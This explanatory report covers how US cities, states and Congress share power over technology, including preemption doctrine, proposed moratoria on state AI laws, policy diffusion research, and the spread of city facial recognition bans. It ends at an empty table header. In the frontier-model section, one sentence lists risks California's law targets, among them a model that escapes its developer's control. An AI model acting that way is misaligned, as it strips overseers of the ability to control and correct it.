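# Do local technology bans spread upward or get preempted? The record in the United States and what it implies for frontier AI

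## How cities, states and Congress share power over technology

In the United States, city councils, state legislatures and Congress can all pass laws about the same technology. A city may forbid its police to use a device, its state may set rules for the companies that sell the device, and Congress may later set one rule for the whole country. When these laws conflict, the higher government's law usually displaces the lower government's law. Lawyers call this preemption.

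Cities and states often regulate a technology before Congress does. San Francisco barred its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and California regulated the developers of the most advanced AI models in 2025. Congress had no comparable statute at the time of either rule. Other governments may copy an early rule, a state or Congress may eventually adopt it, and a higher government may cancel it. The question is which of these tends to happen, under what conditions, and whether the record for older technologies is a useful guide to AI.

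### Where a city's power comes from

The federal Constitution divides power between Washington and the states and never mentions cities, which get their power from their state. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Pennsylvania law that let neighboring cities merge if a majority of their combined voters agreed. Most voters in Allegheny opposed joining Pittsburgh, but Pittsburgh was more than twice as large and its voters outnumbered them. The Court upheld the merger, which abolished Allegheny as a separate city, because cities are subdivisions of the state and wholly under the legislature's control. By the same reasoning, the federal Constitution does not stop a state from canceling a city's ordinances.

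State law determines how much power cities have. The older approach is Dillon's Rule, named after John F. Dillon, an Iowa chief justice of the 1860s who distrusted extravagant and corrupt city governments. *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a Harvard Law Review chapter, explains that under this rule a city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grants necessarily imply, and those that the city cannot do without. When in doubt, judges rule against the city. A council that wanted to ban a new device would need a state grant that covered the ban, and legislatures seldom granted broad powers.

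Reformers responded with home rule. A home rule provision, usually in the state constitution, gives cities a general power to govern themselves, so they don't need a specific grant for each ordinance. Lawyers distinguish between initiative, which is a city's power to act without asking the state, and immunity, which is protection from state laws that cancel what the city did. The early home rule states offered some of both. Missouri began in 1875, and by 1912 twelve states had provisions that let cities run their "municipal affairs" and shielded those affairs from the legislature. But judges decided which affairs were municipal, and they often read the word narrowly. In 1953 the American Municipal Association proposed a different model, which most home rule states now follow. Under it, a city may legislate on anything the state legislature could, but the legislature may cancel any of it.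 In Massachusetts, for example, a city or town can exercise any power that the legislature has authority to delegate, with significant limits, according to the state's guide *What is Home Rule?*

States don't divide neatly into Dillon's Rule and home rule. *Is Home Rule the Answer?*, a paper from the think tank Brookings, found "rampant confusion" among officials about which states follow Dillon's Rule and what it means. Home rule states often still resolve doubts about a city's power against the city, as Dillon's Rule does.

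A state legislature can still override its cities if it does so expressly. Between 1933 and 1982, seventeen states added clauses to their constitutions to protect local power, mostly as instructions to judges. Kansas courts rely on one such clause to require that any override be express, but the clause does not protect cities once the legislature meets that requirement. The Illinois constitution offers more protection by requiring a three-fifths majority for the legislature to preempt local rules in an area that the state has not regulated before.

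Cities in the older home rule states keep some immunity from state law on purely local matters, but few rules about technology are likely to qualify. Most local regulation has some effect beyond the city limits, as the legal scholar Richard Schragger has pointed out. A rule about what a city's own police may use is probably easier to defend as local than a rule about software that a company sells everywhere.

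A state can override local rules with a single sentence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on advanced AI models, displaces local rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that are specifically about how developers of those models manage catastrophic risk. That date is nearly nine months before the governor signed the bill.

### How federal law displaces state law

States are better protected against the federal government than cities are against their states, because states have governing powers that Congress did not give them. But the Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes valid federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so both federal statutes and agency regulations can displace state law. To decide whether they do, courts ask what Congress intended. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer,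 describes the forms that this intent can take.

In express preemption, Congress says in the statute that it overrides state law, and how much it overrides depends heavily on the exact words. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred state laws "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services. The Supreme Court reads that phrase broadly, and held that it barred even state guidelines on fare advertising. The railroad safety statute overrides a state rule only when a federal rule is "covering" the same subject, and the Court reads that word more narrowly.

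Field preemption doesn't require a clause that expressly overrides state law. It applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that courts conclude the states have no room to regulate. Even a state law that matches the federal one is then invalid. Nuclear safety is one such field, but it has turned out to be narrower than the industry hoped. A California law barred new nuclear plants until a state agency found that adequate means existed to store and dispose of the spent fuel. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1983 because it accepted that California was worried about economics and electricity supply, not radiation.

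Conflict preemption covers state laws that clash with federal law. In the Supreme Court's example, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8%. No seller could obey both, so federal law would preempt the state law. A state law can also be preempted if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, even though a company could obey both laws. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon this "obstacle" reasoning, which they say lets judges strike down state laws over goals that Congress never enacted. As of 2023, theirs was a minority position.

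In close cases, judges have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and since 2016 lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies to clauses that expressly preempt state law.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal standard can be a floor, meaning a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules.

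Suppose a state gives AI companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, and Congress then passes a law that gives them 15 days. If the federal law sets a floor, the state's deadline still applies, and a company that reports to both governments within 72 hours complies with both laws. If the federal law sets a ceiling, the state's deadline no longer applies, and companies there can take the full 15 days.

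A federal ceiling can override a state's rule even when a company could obey both laws. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down California rules for slaughterhouses because a federal clause barred state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, even though slaughterhouses could comply with both. A state rule that exactly copies the federal one may survive. The Court has read two statutes with similar wording to allow matching state requirements and to let states attach their own remedies, such as damages for people who are harmed.

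| What Congress does with its 15-day deadline | A state's 72-hour deadline | A state's matching 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a floor and preserves stricter state laws | Survives | Survives |
| Sets a ceiling by barring "additional or different" state rules | Falls | Probably survives |
| Occupies the whole field of incident reporting | Falls | Falls |
| Leaves the question open | Depends on what a court thinks Congress wanted | Probably survives |

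When Congress sets a floor, it usually includes a savings clause, a provision that preserves certain state laws. Under the savings clause in the federal statute on electronic fund transfers, a state law that gives consumers more protection does not count as inconsistent with federal law.

Unless Congress words a law clearly, it is hard to predict whether courts will find that it overrides state law, as two car safety cases show. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a state-law claim that Honda should have fitted a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), federal rules gave carmakers a choice between types of rear seatbelt. The Court let the state-law claim proceed because it decided that preserving this choice was not an important aim of the regulators.

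### Frontier models

The current dispute centers on frontier models, the large general-purpose models that a few companies build at the limit of what is possible. California's statute sets the threshold at 10^26 computational operations in training, including later fine-tuning. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. The law targets catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The legislature had in mind cases such as a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

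Who should regulate frontier AI models is contested partly because a company can train a model in one state and offer it in all fifty, so one state's rule can shape a product for the whole country. President Trump has called for a single federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Critics use "patchwork" to mean differing rules that bind the same company at once. A general argument for federal preemption is that national agencies have more expertise. Opponents answer that states can experiment and are closer to their voters, and that someone has to fill the gap Congress has left. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents California as a test bed on these grounds. Bullock (2025), writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the division of authority over AI is too complex to settle all at once.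 Congress could, for instance, let states go further than the federal standard on one kind of rule and forbid it on another.

### Two kinds of moratorium

The word "moratorium" has two nearly opposite meanings in this debate, so a person who supports "an AI moratorium" could want far more regulation or far less. A moratorium on a technology stops people from building or using it for a time. California's nuclear law had that effect on new plants. A moratorium on state AI laws bars states from passing or enforcing laws about AI for a set period, while companies keep building it.

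In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium that would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The Senate struck the provision on July 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, treats this as a clear rejection, but it did not rule out other versions. By June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House had together drafted a three-year version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

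Whether Congress has the power to ban states from passing AI laws is disputed. Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because it gave an order to the states without forbidding anyone to bet. A ban on passing AI laws looks much the same at first sight.

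Riggs argues in *Moratoria After Murphy* that a moratorium on state AI laws would be constitutional. The Supreme Court said in *Murphy* that the validity of a preemption clause depends on whether it gives rights to private parties or puts restrictions on them, not on how it is phrased. Riggs reads a moratorium as giving everyone a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law. Riggs also argues that Congress doesn't have to replace the state laws it removes with its own regulations, since the Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lacking them.

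The hardest case for this view involves two states. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, a federal freeze on new AI laws begins, and Montana then passes the same ban. Students could still use AI to write essays in Montana but not in California, so it is difficult to name a federal right that both groups hold. Riggs replies that the airline statute already works this way, because it protects airlines from a type of law without entitling them to any particular conduct. The difficulty is smaller for the 2025 House text, which would have suspended both old and new laws. The provision never took effect, so no court tested the argument. Riggs thinks broad preemption without a federal standard would be a bad idea, but that Congress is free to adopt it.

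### What can happen to a local rule

A rule that begins in one city or state can go on to any of these fates:

- Peers copy it. Other cities follow a city, or other states follow a state.
- A higher government adopts it, as when a state takes up a city's rule or Congress takes up a state's.
- It stalls. The rule stays in force where it began and nobody follows.
- The government that passed it repeals or weakens it.
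- The state overrides it, if it is a city's or county's rule.
- Federal law overrides it.

One rule can meet several of these in turn. Imagine that a city bans delivery robots from its sidewalks and eight other cities copy the ban. The state legislature then passes a milder law that sets a speed limit for the robots and cancels every local ban. The nine cities lose their ordinances, but the robots now have a speed limit across the whole state, and there might have been no state law without the first city's ban. Whether the ban spread or failed depends on whether one counts the ordinances or the limits on robots. Congress could later turn the speed limit into a national floor or cancel it.

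## How a local rule gets copied: what research on policy diffusion found

Political scientists speak of policy diffusion only when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of research on how policies cross borders, reports a consensus that diffusion depends on this kind of influence between governments. If nine cities ban delivery robots, eight may have copied the first, or all nine may have reacted separately to similar accidents on their sidewalks. These two cases are hard to tell apart, and much of the research has gone into methods for doing so.

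### The routes

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, describe four routes by which a rule can travel.

- **Learning.** Officials look at what a rule did elsewhere and adopt it if it worked. State policymakers in New York, for example, took comfort from the fact that restaurants had survived local smoking rules.
- **Competition.** A city that restricts smoking in restaurants may lose diners to the next town, so it may wait until its neighbors act.
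- **Imitation.** Officials copy a government because they want their own to resemble it, whatever the rule's effects. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone get burned, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did.
- **Coercion.** A higher government pushes a lower one. Congress got states to raise their drinking ages by threatening their highway money. Coercion can also stop a rule from spreading, as when a state forbids its cities to pass one.

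Scholars who study how policies spread between countries use a similar list. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) gives the example of powerful nations and international lenders that threaten sanctions or promise aid.

Companies provide a fifth route. A company that sells in a large, strict state may find it cheaper to follow that state's rule everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Once it has paid to meet the strict standard, it may also want its competitors held to it, which makes the rule easier for other governments to adopt. The political scientist David Vogel called this upward pull of strict standards on other jurisdictions the "California effect." Car emissions are the usual example, because other states and Congress adopted California's limits. According to Tech Policy Press' *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, scholars expect California's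 laws on privacy and AI to spread to other states in the same way.

Companies can extend the effects of some technology rules to other states, but not others. If a city bans its police from using facial recognition, the vendor can still sell the same software to police elsewhere. But a state's testing requirement for AI models would benefit customers everywhere if the developer offered the same model nationwide.

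### From ranking states to estimating a yearly chance

In *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969), Walker asked why some states act sooner than others. Several writers at the time thought that a state's wealth and industry explained its spending better than its politics did. Walker scored each state on how early it tended to adopt 88 different programs. The states that tended to adopt early were larger, wealthier and more cosmopolitan.

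Critics quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Which States Are Most Innovative* (2012) pointed out that adopting a policy early is not necessarily wise. In 1973, the political scientist Virginia Gray raised a more damaging objection, that the order in which states adopted policies varied so much from one policy to another that a single score might not mean much. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) write that such concerns largely ended the original project.

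Some researchers tried to explain why a state adopted a policy by looking only at its own politics and economy, and others looked only at its neighbors. Neighboring states are often alike, so two of them might start lotteries in the same year because both are short of money. A study that looks only at neighbors would wrongly count this as copying.

Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, addressed this by introducing event history analysis, a technique already common in other social sciences and in biology. The data have one row for each state in each year, starting when the first state adopts the policy. Once a state adopts, it drops out of the data, leaving a "risk set" of states that could still adopt. Researchers then estimate, in a single model, how a state's chance of adopting depends on its own traits and its neighbors' actions. If neighbors seem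 to matter only because they share the same traits, their estimated influence should shrink toward zero once the model includes those traits.

Berry and Berry argued that the two kinds of explanation also belong together in theory. A neighboring state's lottery gives politicians information about what a lottery does and makes it somewhat easier to defend one to voters who dislike the idea. How much this helps depends on whether the politicians already wanted a lottery. Lutter later used the same technique in *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964* to study lotteries up to 2007, and found that adoption depended on state finances, politics, regional competition and how socially acceptable lotteries had become.

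The chance that a state adopts in a given year, if it has not adopted before, is called the hazard, or h. A simple model of how city rules affect it is:

logit(h) = a + b·S

S is the share of the state's population that local rules already cover. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, h/(1 − h), and using it keeps the estimated chance between 0 and 100%. a sets the chance when there are no local rules, and b sets how much local rules raise or lower it. The numbers below are illustrative, with a = −3.9.

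| Share covered (S) | b | a + b·S | Chance per year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | −3.9 | about 2% | about 18% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −2.9 | about 5% | about 41% |
| 0.5 | −2 | −4.9 | under 1% | about 7% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − h)^10, which assumes nothing else changes over the decade. Local rules make a state law more likely if b is positive and less likely if b is negative.

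### Snowballs and pressure valves

Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, estimated whether local antismoking laws made a statewide law more or less likely. They call the first possibility the snowball effect. Local rules can show state politicians that an idea is workable and popular, and restaurant owners in a city with a smoking rule may want the state to impose it on their competitors elsewhere. Shipan and Volden call the second possibility the pressure valve effect. The people who most want a rule tend to live in the cities that pass it first, and they may stop lobbying the state once they have it at home.

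The study covered all 50 states and cities of more than 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. It examined limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and limits on selling cigarettes outside their original packs. Between 31 and 40 states adopted each kind of law in that period. The model also included smoking rates, tobacco growing, lobbying, ideology and health spending.

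On average, local rules made no detectable difference. The estimate of b was −0.68 with a standard error of 0.96, so the true value could easily be zero. But the effect varied with how professional a state's legislature was. Some legislatures are close to full-time, with good salaries, long sessions and large staffs, while others meet briefly and pay little or nothing. Shipan and Volden measured this with an index, P, and found that b was roughly −4.54 + 14.03·P. A typical legislature scored about 0.20, which makes b about −1.7. Michigan scored about 0.5, which makes b about +2.5. The pressure valve effect was stronger in just over half the states, the two effects roughly balanced in about a third, and the snowball effect was stronger in the rest.

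The difference was large in the estimates for restaurant laws, which used legislators' pay in place of the index. Where legislators received no salary, the chance of a state law fell from 4% a year with no local rules to almost zero when local rules covered half the population. At a salary of $35,000, it stayed near 2.5% however many people local rules covered. At $70,000, it rose from under 2% to more than 16%, and a 16% chance each year amounts to about an 83% chance of a state law within a decade.

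The high figure is based on few cases. On average, local restaurant rules covered only about 7% of a state's population, and only about a tenth of the sample had salaries above $55,000, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size at the extremes.

Shipan and Volden's explanation is that full-time legislators have the staff and ambition to pick up ideas from cities, while part-time legislators consider a problem solved once cities have handled it. This explanation is plausible, but the data record only when laws passed, not what legislators were thinking.

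Strong health lobbies also seemed to matter, although the evidence is thinner. For cigarette sales outside the pack, local rules covering another 10% of the population lowered the odds of a state law by 56% where health groups were not among the state's 20 most influential lobbies, but raised them by about 16% where health groups were in the top ten. No clear effect of this kind appeared for restaurants or government buildings. The salary result held for restaurants and government buildings but not for sales outside the pack.

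Influence from other states was easier to detect. In a state with four neighbors, each additional neighbor with a law raised the odds of adoption by 59%. A law in one state doesn't relieve the pressure to pass one in another, so no pressure-valve effect offsets the copying. Arguments may spread along with the laws. *Policy Diffusion*, a later study of smoking restrictions, found that some of the ways people in a state described the restrictions depended on how common these laws were in the states it tended to follow.

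Congress strongly influenced states when it tied funding to what it wanted. In 1992 it threatened to withhold grants from states that did too little to stop cigarette sales to minors, and the odds that a state would restrict sales of cigarettes outside the pack then tripled. Discussion in Congress alone could have the opposite effect. Shipan and Volden, in later work with McCann, found that national debate made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to act, perhaps because they hoped Congress would act instead. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* summarizes this work.

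### Why cities copied one another

In their 2008 study, Shipan and Volden examined why cities follow other cities. They covered the 675 largest U.S. cities over the same years, but replaced the category of laws on packs with a broader one on young people's access to cigarettes. They used a separate measure for each route.

| Route | What they measured | Effect on the odds that a city adopts in a given year |
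|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population in cities with the rule | Up 49% for 10 more percentage points |
| Competition | People in cities within ten miles that lack the rule, relative to the city's own population | Down 33% for an increase of one standard deviation |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state has the rule | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state has a similar law | Down 26% |
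| Coercion | Whether state law preempts local rules | Down 94% |

These estimates come from separate models. When Shipan and Volden put all the routes into one model, the imitation estimate fell by more than half, to about 1.6 times the odds, because a city can also learn from its bigger neighbor. The effects of state law barely changed.

The effect of imitation also faded fastest. When the model used what other cities had done two years earlier, the estimate for imitation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Small cities imitated more and worried more about losing business. A city of 50,000 people had 59% higher odds of adopting if its bigger neighbor had done so, compared with 34% for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. Concern about competition disappeared at a population of about 147,000. The effect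 of state preemption, which the tobacco industry had pursued as a strategy, did not clearly vary with city size.

The study's measure of "learning" shows only how widely a rule had spread, not whether anyone examined its results. Shipan and Volden defend it as an "opportunity to learn" because few cities repealed their smoking laws and health research found the laws effective. They accept that for a policy without such evidence, it would be harder to say what cities were learning.

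### How far to trust these results

Event history analysis can only control for causes that researchers have measured. Activists who expect to lose in the state capital may turn to cities instead. Local rules would then be concentrated in states where a state law was already unlikely, which would look like a pressure valve effect even if the local rules had no effect on the legislature. Both studies contain hints of this. Cities adopted more rules where the tobacco lobby was stronger at the state level, and fewer where state health advocates were strong.

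Adoption counts also don't show what the laws do. A "restaurant restriction" in these data could be a total ban or a requirement for a nonsmoking section, and Shipan and Volden found well over 200 variants of antismoking policy. The counts leave out enforcement. They can also record preemption as spread, because a weak state law that canceled stronger city rules would still count as a state adoption. Shipan and Volden set preemption aside in the 2006 study, though their results held when they excluded states that had already preempted local rules. The same problem arises with the registers that many governments now publish of the AI systems they use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) warns that a policy can spread without becoming uniform.

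Antismoking laws may also be a poor guide to technology laws. Anyone could see whether a town's restaurants stayed open after a smoking rule, and researchers could measure smoking rates. A law meant to prevent a rare AI catastrophe is harder to evaluate quickly, because years without a catastrophe would be likely with or without it. Smoking rules also applied to local businesses, which could complain about competition from the next town, whereas a rule on AI developers applies to a few companies that sell nationwide. Governments will therefore probably learn from the results of such rules more slowly, while lobbying and the companies' own choice to follow one state's rule everywhere will probably matter more.

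None of these estimates covers spread from the states to Congress. There is only one Congress, so researchers can't compare adopters with non-adopters in the same way. Shipan and Volden expected more upward spread where national interest groups could build on state and local successes, but they did not test this.

### Copying in state AI bills

Researchers can detect copying more directly by comparing the wording of bills, since two legislatures rarely write the same long sentence independently. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, proposed measuring how similar state bills are with an algorithm that finds matching sequences of text. Researchers often use such comparisons to search for "model bills", templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes coordination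 among activists, interest groups and policymakers as a key reason that policies spread among states along party lines.

In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) looked for text from three model bills in 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They counted a bill as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a close match in it. A close match scored 80% or more on a measure of how few edits turn one sentence into the other. Twelve bills matched a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, nine matched one that the software company Workday reportedly promoted, and four matched one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. In total, at most 25 bills, or about 1.4%, were highly similar to any of the three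 models.

Five of the twelve bills resembling the Lawyers' Committee model were in Congress. One of them, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, followed the model almost sentence by sentence but dropped its section on data security. Matches with Workday's model fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, and Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed. A match doesn't show who copied whom. Four of the Lawyers' Committee matches date from 2023, and the group released its model only that December, so some of those bills may have come first. The study also did not compare every bill with every other, so it would miss cases where one state borrowed directly from another state's bill.

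In a 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim compared the text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing a bill in their own state or filing duplicates in the same session. States used similar rhetoric, but reuse of text from another state's earlier session was limited. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper that probably uses the same data, describes copying between states as rare and mostly confined to definitions. Low text reuse does not rule out diffusion, because a legislature can take an idea from another state and write its own bill.

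Copying also happens outside legislatures. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compared states' guidance documents for schools by counting the five-, eight- and ten-word phrases they shared. One example it gives of copying involves a TeachAI template and the guidance of West Virginia and Utah. Such guidance needs no legislative vote, which may make it easier to copy than a statute.

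The number of AI bills is a poor measure of how far regulation has spread. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, found that one in four state AI bills only set up task forces, studies or reports. Most bills also fail. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), in a memo disputing the White House's account of state AI laws, noted that states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025 and only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies.

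Whether a bill passes seems to depend heavily on politics within the state. Kim found that AI bills did better when the sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor, when more legislators co-sponsored them, and when the state had greater institutional capacity. Bills did worse in states with larger economies and more educated populations, possibly because more groups there had a stake in them.

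## Facial recognition bans: fast copying among cities, little adoption above them

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photo or video with stored images and returns the most likely matches. Between May 2019 and January 2021, more than a dozen American cities banned their own departments, including the police, from using it. The cities copied one another much more openly than states have copied AI bills. But few states followed, and most that did chose weaker rules. Congress passed no ban.

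### From San Francisco to Portland

San Francisco passed the first ban. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) bars city departments from obtaining, retaining, accessing or using facial recognition or any information that comes from it. The ban is one subsection of a law that requires departments to get the board's approval for surveillance tools of every kind, from license plate readers to software that monitors social media. The board first approved the law 8–1 on May 14, according to WNYC's *San Francisco Approves Ban On Government's Use Of Facial Recognition Technology*. It then amended the text and passed it 10–1 on May 21 and again on June 4, and the law took effect without the mayor's signature.

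The law let the district attorney and the sheriff exempt themselves by certifying in writing that an investigation or prosecution required the technology. The ban did not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. A department did not break the law by receiving a match it hadn't asked for, as long as it logged the match.

The drafters had overlooked ordinary phones, many of which unlock by recognizing their owner's face. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11–0 to fix this with an amendment, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019). The amendment lets departments keep a device with built-in face recognition if they can't delete the feature and don't use it. It also gives the city 30 days to correct a violation before anyone can sue.

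Somerville, a city next to Boston, followed on June 27, 2019, by a vote of 11–0, as JD Supra reported. The draft text, Somerville City Council's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* (2019), applies to city departments, officials, contractors and vendors, and has no list of exceptions. It lets people sue the city for at least $1,000. Ben Ewen-Campen, the councilor who sponsored the ban, wanted to block the technology quickly instead of waiting for a more nuanced policy, according to Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?*

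Oakland's council unanimously approved its ban in July 2019 over the objections of the police department, which wanted to ban only "real-time" use, Government Technology reported. The final vote on September 17 drew no dissent, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), an advocacy group. City staff may not request facial recognition results from anyone else, though receiving them by accident is not a violation. In January 2021, the council widened the ban with its *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021), which also forbids the city to identify people remotely by voice or the way they walk, or to use software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

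On June 24, 2020, all 13 members of Boston's city council voted to ban the city and its officials from using facial recognition, according to Campus Safety's *Boston City Departments Can No Longer Use Facial Recognition* (2020). The ban also stops the city from issuing permits or signing contracts that let others use the technology on its behalf. City staff may still unlock their phones with their faces, use redaction software that can't recognize faces, and comply with a federal law on missing children. Police may also use evidence from facial recognition about a specific crime, as long as nobody in city government produced it or asked for it.

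The ban changed little for Boston's police. The Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) records that the department did not use facial recognition because it considered the technology unreliable. The department's main request was to keep BriefCam, a video analysis program, with its facial recognition switched off.

Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020, when it unanimously passed two ordinances. The first lets city bureaus use the technology only for unlocking devices, for social media applications, and for obscuring faces in recordings before releasing them, according to the City of Portland. The second, the City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, bans businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. It exempts uses required by law, unlocking a person's own or employer-issued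 devices, and automatic face detection in social media. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 a day or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

The private ban drew opposition that the city bans had not. Amazon lobbied Portland's government for the first time, spending $12,000, and a business group asked for exceptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers and others, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). The final text exempts none of these industries. *Portland's Facial-Recognition Ban Sees its First Lawsuit; Baltimore's Ban Expires* (Stein) describes what appears to be the first suit under the ban, against a convenience store chain that allegedly scanned customers' faces at three Portland stores. The plaintiffs asked for at least $10 million.

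Few cities copied this part of Portland's approach. Baltimore's 2021 ordinance covered businesses but not the city police. Route Fifty's *What One City Hopes to Learn by Pausing Use of Facial Recognition* (2021) called this unique. The Baltimore police department was then legally a state agency. The ordinance had a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and expired on December 31, 2022.

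Counts of bans vary by source and by what they include. The Markup examined 17 local bans in January 2021. By March 2023, 21 local governments outside Vermont had at some point banned police use, according to a count by the campaign group Fight for the Future reported in Governing. If the two lists are comparable, about four-fifths of the bans came in the first twenty months. Anchorage, Alaska, added one in 2023. In December 2025, the Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counted 23 localities with any law specifically on facial recognition, including laws that only set conditions, so local bans have probably not become much more common since 2023.

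### Why cities copied so quickly

The wording of the ordinances is good evidence that cities copied one another. Somerville and Boston define "face surveillance" in almost the same words, and Boston's preamble names four other Massachusetts communities that had already acted. Both ordinances also let residents seek a "writ of mandate", a phrase that appears in San Francisco's and Oakland's ordinances. This is California's usual name for a court order that compels an official to act, which Massachusetts lawyers would normally call "mandamus".

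The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) connected many of these campaigns. It had already promoted model laws that give city councils control over police surveillance tools. According to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills*, these laws generally require transparency and council approval rather than banning the tools, and fourteen cities had one after New York City adopted its own. A city with such a law could ban facial recognition by adding a few lines, as Oakland did with its 2018 ordinance.

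The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition* gave other cities a text to adopt, with blanks for their names. Its main prohibition closely follows San Francisco's, and it repeats San Francisco's finding that the danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs" the technology's benefits. This version of the model lists San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley as already having bans, so it can't be the source of theirs.

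Supporters of the bans also had evidence of bias. They often cited an MIT study that found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women in programs that guessed whether a face was male or female, which is a different task from identifying a suspect. In December 2019, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of actual face matching. Many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

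Accuracy has since improved greatly. The best algorithms in NIST's tests now have error rates well below 1% on good photos, although many still make more false matches for some groups than for others. Police photos are often worse than test photos. Governing cites a law review article in which one algorithm's false positive rate reached 7.1% for images like those from surveillance or ATM cameras, far higher than for mugshots. Officers also choose which photo to submit and decide whether a suggested match is right, and a test of the algorithm alone doesn't measure those choices.

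Michigan police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and two young daughters after a false facial recognition match. An ACLU complaint had made the case public by the time Boston voted, according to the ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020). A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, counted five Black men who were falsely arrested between 2020 and 2022 because of facial recognition.

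The killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020, and the protests that followed, made police reform urgent in many cities. Minneapolis banned facial recognition in February 2021. In Motherboard's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It?*, Munira Mohammed, who worked on that campaign for the ACLU of Minnesota, said the argument would have been harder to make to white residents before the summer of 2020. But the protests can't explain how the bans began, because San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland had passed theirs in 2019.

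In June 2020, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, which it later extended indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell to U.S. police until there was a national law. These announcements gave the bans more legitimacy, but specialist vendors kept selling to police.

The bans were also easy to copy. Unlike a smoking rule for restaurants, a limit on a city's own police doesn't risk sending customers to the next town, and some of the affected departments didn't use the technology anyway. Most of the bans passed before officials could have learned from the results, in the way Shipan and Volden describe, by comparing crime or arrests in cities with and without bans. Imitation and shared campaigning fit the speed of adoption better than learning does.

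### What the states did

Counts of "facial recognition laws" often combine different kinds of state limits. A ban forbids a search, a warrant rule allows it if a judge approves, and a reporting rule allows it if the agency documents what it does. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, similarly distinguishes the American bans and moratoriums from more detailed rules on use.

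| State and year | Main rule | Type |
|---|---|---|
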